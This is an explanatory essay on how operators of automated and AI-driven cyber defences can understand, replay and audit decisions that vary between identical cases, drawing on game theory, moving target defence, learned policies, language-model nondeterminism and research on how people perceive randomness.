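# Making automated security decisions understandable to the people who oversee them

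## Automated defences and the operators who answer for them

Automated cyber defence is software that monitors an organisation's computers for signs of attack and acts on what it finds, with little or no human help. It may block a connection, lock an account or cut a laptop off from the network. A human operator supervises the software or acts on its output, and still answers for what it does. Sooner or later, the operator has to explain or reverse one of its decisions, or work out whether the software has gone wrong. These tasks are harder when a defence acts differently in cases that look the same. Some defences do this because they randomise on purpose, learn as they run, or use a language model whose output varies.

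### The security operations centre

Many operators work as analysts in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems and handles security alerts. Detection software raises an alert when some activity, such as a log-in from an unfamiliar country or a program starting to encrypt files, matches a known sign of attack or departs from the usual pattern. Most alerts turn out to be caused by harmless activity.

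In detection, software compares a stream of recorded events with its rules and flags matches as alerts. In triage, which comes next, an analyst or another program decides which alerts deserve a closer look, and in what order. Response means acting against an attack, such as by isolating a machine, resetting a password or restoring damaged files. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which junior analysts do the first triage, a second tier investigates and escalates incidents, and a third hunts for intruders whom no alert has revealed. Errors have different consequences at each step, since a bad triage decision leaves an alert unread while a bad response can stop somebody from working.

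SOCs turned to software for triage because they receive so many alerts and very few of them matter. Large organisations record tens to hundreds of billions of events a day, according to the practitioner reports that Ndichu and colleagues cite, and their detection rules turn these into hundreds or thousands of alerts per shift. In one large SOC, researchers could link only about 0.01% of daily alerts to true attacks. At that rate, even a very good filter passes on mostly false alerts. Suppose a filter catches 99% of real attacks and wrongly passes on 1% of harmless alerts. Out of a million alerts, 100 of them real, it passes on 99 real ones and 9,999 false ones, so an analyst who opens an alert from the filtered queue has about one chance in a hundred of finding an attack.

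Analysts who work through such a queue all day suffer from alert fatigue. The survey defines this by measurable limits, which each site sets for itself. A SOC has the problem when its analysts label too many harmless alerts malicious, leave too large a share of alerts undecided, or lose too much accuracy during a shift. Tired analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alert or skimming for those the tool has scored as severe, and a careful attacker can go unnoticed among the alerts they miss. Machine learning can shorten the queue, but only a small number of the survey's 87 core studies tested their methods in production or in the field.

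### Why organisations automate the response

Automated response software changes the network itself, unlike triage software, which changes what an analyst looks at. The main argument for allowing this is that attacks now move faster than people can respond.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises British organisations on computer security, made the most recent version of the argument on 24 November 2026 in a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The post is about "agentic offensive frameworks", software in which AI agents carry out an attack step by step. Security teams built these tools for red teaming, which means attacking one's own systems to find their flaws, but criminals now use them too. Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted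 attacks since September, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents. The agency named Artex as the predominant framework at the moment, and Artex was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October. Compared with human attackers who lack such tools, the frameworks work faster, search more exhaustively, learn at once from a failed attempt and cost little to run at scale. Security companies are also tracking the rise, according to Johnson (2026) in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, described firms that have begun to refuse work because they are short of staff, though others in the industry disputed this account.

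The NCSC's warning supports the claim about speed more strongly than it supports any particular remedy. The agency stressed that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It added that the frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least until someone builds a stealthier one. An organisation could read this as a reason to patch its servers and revoke its forgotten keys before buying automated defences.

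Automated defences are not ready either, by the NCSC's own account. In September David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that attacks would probably grow while automated defences struggled to keep pace, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Chismon's post for the NCSC, *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), opens with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake to the effect that attackers have technical problems and defenders have political ones. For example, isolating a computer takes one command, but it disrupts the work of the person using it, and that person's manager may object.

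Cyber defence is clearly becoming more automated. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists automating mitigation and response as one of three ways defenders can use AI, alongside hardening systems and improving detection and investigation. Computer Weekly reported that the NCSC is planning a national capability, Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing human intervention. Parts of it remain a research problem. The Record noted that automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair of the flaws it finds does not.

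Alexander Kott (2023) makes the more radical case that some systems will have no human defender within reach. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* describes a design from a NATO-based research project: a software agent that lives on the machine it protects and is "a doer, not merely a watcher". The central example is a fast-moving vehicle that an attacker has taken over. No security expert is on board, the malware may have cut or faked the link to the remote operations centre, and the response has to come within seconds. The argument applies only in part to an office network with a staffed SOC, which is a much milder setting. But the risk that Kott attaches to any defence that acts applies there too: it may damage a friendly computer, and its designers have to weigh that harm against the losses from doing nothing. The agent should normally compare several plans before it acts, but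 when time runs short it may fall back on simple if-then rules, so an operator who later asks why it preferred one plan to another may find that it never compared any.

### The adaptive-security loop

A defence of this kind uses adaptive security, which means it changes its own settings or actions at run time in response to what it observes. Engineers commonly describe the process as a loop of four activities: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. *Sustainable Adaptive Security* (Pasquale, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2023) applies this loop to a smart home with a Wi-Fi network and an electronic door lock. The security goal is that the door opens only when a tenant intends it to.

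Monitoring detects something unusual, in this case an unknown device that has joined the Wi-Fi. Analysis checks whether it could lead to harm. The system uses a model of the house and finds a sequence of events that would break the security goal: the tenant leaves and shuts the door, the new device sends the lock a command to open, and an outsider walks in. Planning looks for a change that would prevent this sequence, such as a rule that the new device may not send "open" commands. Execution applies the rule, and monitoring continues under the new settings.

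People can be involved at every step of the loop. The tenant may be the only one who knows whether the device belongs to a burglar or is a new smart speaker, and without that information the system may block the wrong thing. An engineer may have to diagnose an anomaly that the software cannot, or choose between barring the device from the lock and removing it from the network altogether. Sometimes the automated fix works but leaves the underlying problem in place. If strange devices keep joining, the system may learn to refuse every new device, when the real fault is a weak Wi-Fi password.

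Pasquale and colleagues also say that when the system involves a person, it should show what it has detected (observability) and why the proposed measure is necessary (transparency). If an engineer is going to change the measure, the system should also show which changes are possible without creating new vulnerabilities (intelligibility). They warn that an abrupt notification with no reason given can lower the tenant's trust in the system, but they base this on a worked example and did not test it on tenants.

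### Approving, watching, stopping

How much a person can do about an automated decision depends on whether they are in, on or out of the loop. The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026, which formal guidance will eventually replace, covers AI agents of all kinds, including defensive ones (Mascellino, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, 2026). It distinguishes three arrangements, described in Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody reviews the actions.

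Approval in advance gives the operator the most control but takes the most time, and automation was supposed to save time. On-the-loop supervision keeps the speed, but the operator sees most decisions only after they are made. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC wants human oversight together with technical limits on the agent, real-time monitoring, and named individuals or groups responsible for what the agent does. It also wants the organisation to be able to halt an agent immediately. To do this, the operator may have to cut the agent's network access and its link to the AI model behind it, as well as stop the program. Kott argues that when a defence shares work with a remote centre, the two need a clear protocol for handing control over and back, or their actions may interfere with each other.

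Other NCSC guidance makes understanding an agent a condition of using it. Organisations should decide before deployment who owns an agent, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. An agent whose actions they cannot understand, monitor or contain "is not ready for deployment", according to the guidance quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The word "understand" is ambiguous, because an operator may need to understand quite different things.

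### One laptop on two days

In an invented example, a company runs an automated defence on its office network, with an operator on the loop. On Tuesday afternoon an employee's laptop sends 2 GB of data to an outside address, which is unusual for that laptop, and the defence isolates it. The isolation expires overnight. On Wednesday afternoon the same laptop sends another 2 GB to the same address. The operator's screen looks the same as it did on Tuesday, but this time the defence allows the transfer.

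The employee, who lost half a day's work on Tuesday, wants to know why. The operator has to justify Tuesday's isolation with a reason that the employee can follow and, if it is a poor one, dispute. A single-decision explanation, which describes why the system took one particular action, partly meets this need. "The transfer was forty times larger than this laptop's daily average" might have satisfied the employee on Tuesday evening. By Wednesday it will not, because the same was true of the transfer that the system allowed. The employee is now asking a contrastive question, why the system took one action and not the other, and the operator has to identify a relevant difference between the two days or admit that there was none.

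The operator also has to decide whether to intervene while Wednesday's transfer is still running. A connection that uploads 100 megabits a second can send 2 GB in under three minutes, so even an accurate account of the system's reasoning is no use if it is long. The operator needs to know how strong the evidence of theft is, what isolating the laptop by hand would interrupt, and whether the defence has information that the screen does not show. The operator needed the same kind of information on Tuesday to decide whether to override the defence and put the laptop back on the network.

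The operator then has to work out whether the defence is broken. Neither decision alone can settle this, and a good explanation of each might not settle it either. A faulty defence could produce exactly this pair of outcomes, but so could one that randomises on purpose and is working as designed. The operator needs a policy-level explanation, which describes how the system tends to act across situations and why, together with enough of the system's record to check whether it is acting that way. The principles that Pasquale and colleagues list fit the first two needs fairly well. Observability and transparency help to justify a decision, and intelligibility helps an engineer to change one. But none of the principles gives the operator a standard for telling odd but correct behaviour from a fault.

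The word "trust" has two meanings in this example. Operator trust is the operator's attitude towards the automated tool. Machine trust is a value that the system computes about a user, device or component and uses in its decisions. Reliance is whether the operator accepts, checks or rejects the tool's output. The defence may have held a low trust value for the laptop on Tuesday and a higher one on Wednesday, which would explain the difference without any fault in the system. The operator, who cannot see that value, may trust the defence less after those two days. If it isolates another laptop on Thursday, while thirty alerts are waiting in the queue, the operator may still accept the isolation without checking it.

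## What makes a defence nondeterministic

A defence is nondeterministic for its operator if the same information on the operator's screen can lead to more than one action. Its action is a = f(o, h, u), where o is what the screen shows, h is stored information that the screen leaves out, and u is anything that varies by chance between runs, such as a random draw. Computer scientists usually use a narrower definition, in which the action can vary even when o and h both stay fixed. Some defences that puzzle their operators are deterministic under that definition. Adding a column to the screen can move information from h to o, which makes the defence more predictable for its operator without changing how it acts.

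A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The action can vary because the designers randomise it on purpose, because a learned policy outputs probabilities, because stored state that the operator cannot see changes, or because a language model's output varies. Any of these causes could explain why the defence in the laptop example isolated the machine on Tuesday and allowed the same transfer on Wednesday. The causes differ in whether an engineer could replay the two decisions by running the software again on the logged data and getting the same actions.

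### Randomising on purpose

Suppose a company has two servers and can inspect only one each day. The first is worth 4 to an attacker and the second is worth 1. Each day the attacker attacks one server and gains its value if the company is not inspecting it. The game is zero-sum, so the company loses whatever the attacker gains.

| | Attack the first server | Attack the second server |
|---|---|---|
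| Inspect the first server | 0 | 1 |
| Inspect the second server | 4 | 0 |

A defender who always inspects the first server concedes 1 a day once the attacker notices, and one who always inspects the second concedes 4. Suppose the defender instead inspects the first server with probability p. An attack on the first server then gains 4(1 − p) on average, and an attack on the second gains p. Raising p makes the first attack less profitable and the second more so, so the defender does best when the two gains are equal. Setting 4(1 − p) = p gives p = 4/5, and either attack then gains 0.8 on average. A policy that deliberately chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy.

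No other policy guarantees the defender a smaller loss, because an attacker can gain 0.8 on average, whichever server the defender inspects, by attacking the first server one day in five at random.

The defender also needs to randomize, because the right inspection frequencies alone are not enough. If a fixed calendar puts the inspection on the first server for four days and on the second for one, an attacker who learns the calendar takes 1 on each of the first four days and 4 on the fifth, an average of 1.6 a day. The defender would lose less by never inspecting the second server.

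The mixed strategy protects against an attacker who studies the defender's habits, but it can do worse than a fixed choice against a careless one. If the attacker tosses a coin each day, always inspecting the first server would concede only 0.5, compared with 0.8 for the mixed strategy. The 0.8 guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the 4/5 probability, provided that each day's draw stays secret.

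The company with the laptop might randomise for a similar reason. An employee loses half a day's work whenever a laptop is isolated, so the defence could isolate the laptop after a large transfer with probability 0.8. It would then treat two identical transfers differently 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). An engineer could replay both decisions if the log held the probabilities and the random numbers drawn. If the defence drew 0.31 on Tuesday and 0.87 on Wednesday, for example, it would isolate the laptop only on Tuesday, because only 0.31 is below 0.8. The replay would also show that nothing about the laptop explained the difference.

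### Moving target defence

Designers can randomise the network itself as well as the response to an event. A moving target defence keeps changing addresses, software or layout so that an attacker's knowledge goes stale. Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security*, describe any such defence by three parts:

- The configuration set holds the arrangements among which the system can switch, and so defines what moves.
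- The timing function determines when it switches.
- The movement strategy takes the history of past configurations and picks the next one.

One design, Random Host Mutation, gives each machine a random virtual address. The configuration set is every possible matching of virtual addresses to machines, the timing function might trigger a new matching every ten minutes, and the movement strategy picks each matching at random. Administrators often choose the set and the timing to suit the threat they expect. But Sengupta and colleagues argue that the movement strategy must be random, because an attacker with enough time can learn a deterministic one.

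*Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) lists many other things a defence can change, including port numbers, operating systems, virtual machines and the layout of a program's memory. It sorts the techniques into shuffling (rearranging the settings), diversity (swapping in different software that does the same job) and redundancy (running several copies). It treats deception, which deliberately feeds the attacker false information, as separate. In a survey by Farris and Cybenko that the paper summarises, experts rated randomised memory layouts and instruction sets among the best techniques for their cost, and network randomisation the worst. The survey measured effectiveness only by how much extra work a technique made for the attacker. Operators might also prefer the top-rated techniques, because few of them ever look at a program's memory layout but all of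 them read network addresses.

Under Random Host Mutation, a laptop could have one virtual address on Tuesday and another on Wednesday. An operator who searched Wednesday's log for Tuesday's address might find a different computer's activity. Replay is straightforward if the defence logs each address assignment and the time it took effect, but nearly impossible without those records.

### Learned policies

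A designer can calculate the 4/5 in the server game because the game has two servers and known values. For a real network, engineers may instead train a policy by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. The trained policy is often a neural network that takes a description of the situation and outputs a probability for each action. The software then chooses an action at random according to those probabilities.

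*Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) describes a choice such a defence might face. Immediately isolating a compromised machine reduces the risk but may alert the intruder. Letting the intruder carry on in a controlled environment reveals more about what they want. For the laptop, a learned policy might assign a probability of 0.6 to isolating and 0.4 to watching, and draw "isolate" on Tuesday and "watch" on Wednesday. To the operator, watching would look the same as allowing the transfer.

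The 0.6 probability came from training, not from a person's decision. It may be close to the best mixed strategy, or it may be left over from training that stopped too early, and overseers cannot tell which from the number alone. A team can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable action, but an attacker can then learn the pattern.

To reproduce a decision sampled from a learned policy, an engineer needs the network's exact weights at the time, all of its input, and the random number used. This is feasible if the policy stays fixed after training. But the agents that Li and Zhu describe keep a memory of past incidents and change their strategies as they learn, so the engineer would need a saved copy of the agent for every decision.

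### Hidden and changing state

A defence with no randomness can still look random when its decisions depend on stored information that the operator cannot see. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) describes one such detection pipeline, tested mostly in a simulated company. The pipeline keeps a risk value r between 0 and 1 for each person, device and service. Each new suspicious signal has a weight w and changes r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w). Between signals, r halves every six hours. In the simplest case, the pipeline raises an alert when two signals together bring r to 0.7.

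Suppose the company's defence uses the same arithmetic and isolates a laptop when its risk reaches 0.7. Shortly before Tuesday's transfer, an odd log-in had raised the laptop's risk to 0.5. The transfer also has a weight of 0.5, so the risk rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and the defence isolates the laptop. By Wednesday afternoon, four half-lives later, the risk has fallen to about 0.05. An identical transfer then raises the risk to only 0.52, so the defence allows it.

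The decay limits false alarms. When Canale lengthened the half-life from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 a day to 120, because harmless oddities piled up faster than evidence of attacks.

Other machines can change the outcome too. In the version Canale recommends, the pipeline divides a signal's score by 1 + f/10, where f is the number of times a day the rule behind it fires. If a new backup program makes the large-transfer rule fire ten times a day across the company, the weight of this laptop's transfer falls by half. A baseline that keeps learning could also count the outside address as new on Tuesday and familiar on Wednesday because of Tuesday's transfer. Administrators may also change the threshold. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) suggests lowering it when an organisation knows it is a target and restoring it in quieter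 periods.

Retraining can change a tool's behaviour more than any of these adjustments can. Canale trained a small triage model twice by reinforcement learning with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random draws. One version wrongly closed 43% of the alerts about a kind of attack absent from its training, and the other wrongly closed 70%.

In principle, an engineer who has the risk values, weights, baselines, threshold and software version for both days can replay the decisions and get the same two actions every time. A log that records only the alerts and the actions does not contain enough information to do this.

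### How often language models change their verdict

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours them. At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token, which should make the answer repeatable.

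Eilertsen and colleagues measured the variation using an invented security alert that said only "Suspicious behaviour". They paired it with half an hour of web server logs, once from an attack and once from a quiet period. Four models each investigated each case 100 times. In every run, the model chose the log searches in one call, summarised the results in a second, and gave the verdict in a third.

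| Model | Attack logs: malicious / benign / uncertain | Quiet logs: malicious / benign / uncertain | Chance that two runs disagree: attack, quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0%, 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 / 0 / 6 | 1 / 89 / 10 | 11%, 20% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95 / 3 / 2 | 1 / 85 / 14 | 10%, 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 / 4 / 15 | 0 / 52 / 48 | 32%, 50% |

The last column is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. For Gemma on the attack logs, that is 1 − (0.81² + 0.04² + 0.15²) = 0.32. GPT-5-mini's answers never varied between runs, but it answered "uncertain" to every quiet case, so it would have saved an analyst no work on those cases. The experiment used one imaginary alert and small models that are now well behind the best, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

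Results from later in 2026 are mixed. When Canale repeated the triage of 169 alerts at temperature zero with Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, every alert got the same verdict as before, but the stronger Gemini 4, which reasons before it answers, was not deterministic. In *MARS* (2026), three models judged 59 program files ten times each, by three methods, at a temperature of 0.1 for the main step. All ten runs agreed on between 36.7% and 93.1% of the files, depending on the model, the method and the type of file. Verdicts usually varied less when "suspicious" and "malicious" were both counted simply as alerts. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar for web attacks. Two runs agreed on the broadest label about 98% to 99% of the time, but on the most detailed label only 71% to 87%.

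Agents that run their own searches have more chances to diverge. *Agentic Security* (2026), which is about AI agents that test systems for weaknesses, shows that if each decision repeats with a probability of at most κ, two runs of L decisions match completely with a probability of at most κ^L. With κ = 0.99 and L = 100, that limit is about 37%. Different routes can still lead to the same verdict. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), models investigating security incidents got fairly similar scores from run to run, although they did not consistently use the same commands.

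Sometimes, though, the route matters a great deal. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, had agents investigate 1,247 alerts by searching the logs. One common type of agent dismissed 98.6% of the real attacks when all its searches returned nothing, and 30.3% when at least one returned records. They ran each agent once per alert, so the study didn't measure repeatability, and harder cases may also produce more empty searches. But the result suggests how the laptop could get two verdicts. The agent might search for the outside address on Tuesday, find earlier traffic to it and recommend isolation, then search for the employee's name on Wednesday, find nothing and close the alert.

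A majority vote over several runs is an obvious remedy. In *HIDBench* (2026), a test of intrusion detection, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3 gave near-random results with a single answer and competitive ones with a vote of three, while Claude Opus 4.6 was stable without voting. Voting helps most when a model already gives one answer clearly more often than the other. If runs are independent, a vote of three would raise Gemma's 81% on the attack logs to about 91%, but its 52% on the quiet logs only to 53%.

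### Why temperature zero is not enough

Lowering the temperature makes verdicts more consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), where models graded other models' answers, lowering it from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model and from 13.9% to 7.9% for another.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can affect the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A language model performs an enormous number of such sums for every token. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the order changes because a server saves time by processing many users' requests together in a batch, and the chips split up their sums differently depending on the batch's size.

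*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the same batch can give the same result every time, so rounding alone would not make the output vary. The output varies because the user's request lands in a different batch on each run. The resulting differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that they can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal scores. Every later token then builds on a different text. Wednesday's verdict on the laptop could therefore differ from Tuesday's because other people were sending the same server more requests. The type and number of chips and the precision of the arithmetic can also change the output, according to research that *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reviews.

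Customers of commercial models often cannot set the temperature to zero. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, sent the same 70 requests five times a day for two days to 14 commercial deployments (a deployment being one model reached through one provider's service). The models judged whether documents met a requirement, a task that differs from triage but also produces a label and a reason. Eight deployments rejected temperature zero, and four accepted the setting but ignored it, according to the provider's documentation. In 12 of the 14 deployments, the label changed for at least one request. Within a single day, GPT-6 Astra changed its label on 6 of the 70 requests through OpenAI's service, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 11 through Anthropic's. Claude Opus 5.5 also cited different passages as evidence on 23 requests,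 so an operator could see the same verdict with different stated grounds.

### Replaying a language model's verdict

An organisation that runs its own model can make the output repeatable. Suzuki served an open model, Gemma 4 31B, with software that makes each answer independent of the batch. All 350 outputs matched those of an earlier run that sent the requests one at a time. With that feature off and everything else the same, the output varied on 58 of 70 requests and the label on 5. The feature made the run 18% slower. Exact replay also required the same model of chip and the same server settings. A security agent would need saved copies of its search results as well, because live logs keep growing.

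An engineer using a commercial model can look up a stored answer but may not be able to reproduce it. When Suzuki ran Gemini 3.8 Flash through both of Google's services, the labels stayed the same all day, but one or two changed the next day under the same model name. Providers also withdraw models, as happened with two of the models in *MARS*.

That system does allow a partial replay. In one of its modes, the language model only lists claims about a file, such as suspicious functions it uses, and a fixed rule adds up points for the claims to reach a verdict. Rerunning the rule on the stored claims reproduced the original label in all 9,456 cases, including 2,366 from the withdrawn models. An engineer can check how the claims led to the verdict, but not why the model made them. This mode was less accurate than asking the model directly for a verdict, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points across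 all six models in the main comparison.

Canale limits the variation by leaving fewer decisions to the model. In the recommended pipeline, fixed rules send the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the language model is allowed to close only some of the rest. Of the 127 simulated attacks that the pipeline detected, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's answers. The other 25 depended on the model, and all of them reached analysts too. In a second set of simulations, 23 attacks depended on the model, and it kept four of them from reaching analysts.

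## Why operators struggle to reason about varying decisions

An operator who sees a defence isolate a laptop on Tuesday and allow the same transfer on Wednesday will look for a difference between the two days. If the defence acts at random, a short argument suggests that the search will fail:

1. Operators learn how a tool behaves by comparing like cases.
2. When a random draw makes the defence act differently in two like cases, nothing in the cases themselves accounts for the difference.
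3. So "why on Tuesday and not on Wednesday?" has only a policy-level answer, about how often the defence isolates laptops in such cases and why.
4. One surprising action cannot show whether the defence is following its policy or has gone wrong.

The argument holds up fairly well, but it covers fewer defences than it seems to, and its last step has an important exception.

### Learning a tool from like cases

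*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how people learn to use an unfamiliar tool. Online workers judged whether objects on a simulated assembly line were defective, and an AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each. Accepting the recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead press a button to get the true answer, but this earned them nothing. They could not judge the objects themselves, so they could make money only by learning where Marvin failed.

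In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle and on nothing else. One worker lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those, then lost more on small blue circles and eventually worked out that colour did not matter. The worker learned this by comparing like cases, which took about half the session.

The researchers then made the errors partly random. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the difficult objects and never on the others, the share of workers making the best choice still rose over time, towards 100%. When it failed on 85% of the difficult objects and also on 15% of the easy ones, the share stayed close to 50%. This last result is weaker evidence than it appears, because each condition began with only 25 workers and there was little reward for learning the pattern. Accepting Marvin's answer on an easy object in that condition earned 0.85 × 4 − 0.15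 × 16 = 1 cent on average. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few studies have compared different patterns of error.

A defence that isolates 80% of large transfers and no small ones resembles the versions that workers could learn. Its operator could probably discover that only large transfers lead to isolation, but still couldn't predict which large transfers would.

Security analysts seem to depend heavily on experience of this kind. Reeves and Ashenden (2023), in *Understanding decision making in security operations centres*, describe a study that placed computer science students in three SOCs as working analysts. The analysts there often followed hunches, which were commonly right but hard for even experienced people to explain. Other research they review reports that managers are reluctant to introduce anything that might disturb this tacit knowledge. Reeves and Ashenden's own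 evidence comes from four interviews about decoy systems, so it bears only indirectly on defences that randomise.

Analysts can learn a tool from its manual as well as by comparing cases. Skilled teams become predictable to one another through long experience, as Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) point out in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, but organisations with high staff turnover rely on written procedures instead. SOCs also have high turnover, so a new analyst may learn a defence mainly from its manual. The manual will help only if it states that the defence randomises. Otherwise, the analyst may assume that the defence works like older software. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026) argue in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* that expectations formed on deterministic technology mislead people about generative AI.

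### Nothing in the case to point to

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses a definition from earlier work, in which an explanation is "an assignment of causal responsibility". To answer a contrastive question, the operator has to assign that responsibility to a difference between the two cases. If the defence isolates large transfers with probability 0.8, the only difference that mattered may be the random number it drew each day.

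An engineer with the log can identify the random number drawn as a cause of the decision, but that number gives the employee nothing to dispute or to do differently next time. It also does not help the operator predict the next decision, because each draw is independent of the last.

The claim fails for defences that only look random. If the laptop was isolated on Tuesday after an odd log-in had raised its stored risk value, the log-in is a contrastive cause that the operator could not see. An operator who attributed the isolation to chance would be wrong, and might stop looking for the log-in. In mixed cases, a log-in that raised the probability of isolation from 0.3 to 0.8 explains why isolation was more likely on Tuesday, but not why it happened.

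When the decision was random, the operator can still explain the policy to the employee. The defence isolates four in five transfers of this size, so a thief cannot count on getting data out, and staff lose less work than if it isolated them all. Airport travellers whose bags are picked for a random search get much the same explanation, and many seem to accept it. The operator can also say that the defence considered isolation because the transfer was forty times the laptop's daily average. The only thing the operator cannot explain from the facts of the case is why the defence decided differently on the two days.

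Two cases are far too few to check the policy-level answer. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) raises a similar difficulty for random policies in multi-agent settings, where people must interpret decisions from small samples.

### Telling a fault from an unlucky draw

Suppose a faulty update may have lowered a defence's isolation rate for large transfers from 80% to 60%. The faulty defence would allow 40% of these transfers instead of 20%, so a single allowed transfer is twice as likely if the fault exists. An operator who put the chance of a fault at 1 in 20 before seeing an allowed transfer should now put it at about 1 in 10, which is a reason to keep watching but hardly enough to justify switching the defence off.

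The exception is an action that the policy always forbids. If the defence isolates a payment server that it must never isolate, the operator can tell that something is wrong without comparing the decision with another case.

For a change of rate, the number of cases needed follows from a standard formula. The operator wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rate is still 80%, and an 80% chance of noticing if it has fallen to 60%. These two requirements supply the constants 1.96 and 0.84:

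n = [(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 36

In 36 comparable cases, a healthy defence isolates about 29 laptops and the faulty one about 22. The operator would suspect that the isolation rate had fallen if the count were 24 or lower. The formula for the number of cases is approximate, and an exact calculation requires a few more.

The number of cases needed depends heavily on the size of the change. By the same formula, a fall to 40% takes about 9 cases to detect, but a fall to 70% takes about 137. The formula also assumes that the operator knows the old rate was 80%. An operator who must estimate that rate from past records needs about 82 cases from before the suspected change and another 82 from after it.

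An email filter might handle thirty-six similar messages in a morning. But large transfers from office laptops to outside addresses might happen only once a week, so the test would take more than eight months. In that time, a faulty defence would let through about seven transfers that a working one would have stopped. The organisation would probably also retrain or reconfigure the defence before the test ended, and the operator would have to start counting again.

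An operator could reach 36 cases sooner by counting a wider range of them as comparable, but the overall rate would then depend on the mix of cases. Suppose the defence isolates laptops 80% of the time and servers 40% of the time. If the operator pools the two and half of the recent cases happen to involve servers, the overall rate will be 60% even though the defence is working correctly. Rare decisions, such as isolating an important server, are therefore the hardest to check by counting, and they are often the most disruptive when they go wrong.

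An engineer who can read the probabilities in the defence's log may not need to count decisions, because a logged 0.6 where the designers set 0.8 shows the fault immediately.

### How people misread random sequences

An operator who judges by eye instead of counting is likely to do worse than the formula suggests, because people expect random sequences to switch more often than they do. *The role of the working memory storage component in a random-like series* summarises coin-toss experiments in which people rated sequences that switched 60% to 70% of the time as more random than those that switched 50% of the time, the average for a fair coin. *Position biases in sequential location selection* (2022) concludes from such research that people are rather poor at telling random sequences from non-random ones.

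A defence that isolates 80% of cases switches between isolating and allowing from one case to the next only 32% of the time, and it has a 21% chance of isolating any given seven cases in a row. After such a run, an operator might reasonably conclude that the defence always isolates large transfers, and think it is faulty when it allows the eighth. Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, cite several studies in which people judged sequences too streaky to be random when the two outcomes occurred at unequal rates.

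In six experiments, Rao and Hastie showed people sequences of eight outcomes and asked what would come next. The sequences supposedly came from a random mechanical device, a person pursuing a goal, or a financial market. Participants mostly expected a streak to continue, and more strongly the longer the streak was. That makes sense for anyone unsure of the underlying rate, since a streak is evidence about it. But when participants knew that a mechanical device produced each outcome exactly half the time, many expected the streak to end. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a random process makes up for its recent results.

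Rao and Hastie favour the economist Matthew Rabin's explanation that people reason as if a random process drew its outcomes from a small urn without putting them back. Applied to the defence, the urn might hold eight slips marked "isolate" and two marked "allow". After five isolations, three "isolate" and two "allow" slips would remain, so an operator who thinks this way would put the chance of an allowed transfer at 40% when it is still 20%. After two allowed transfers in a row, no "allow" slips would remain, and the operator would take a third as proof of a fault. Yet a defence that is working correctly has about a 49% chance of allowing two transfers in a row at least once in its first 20 cases.

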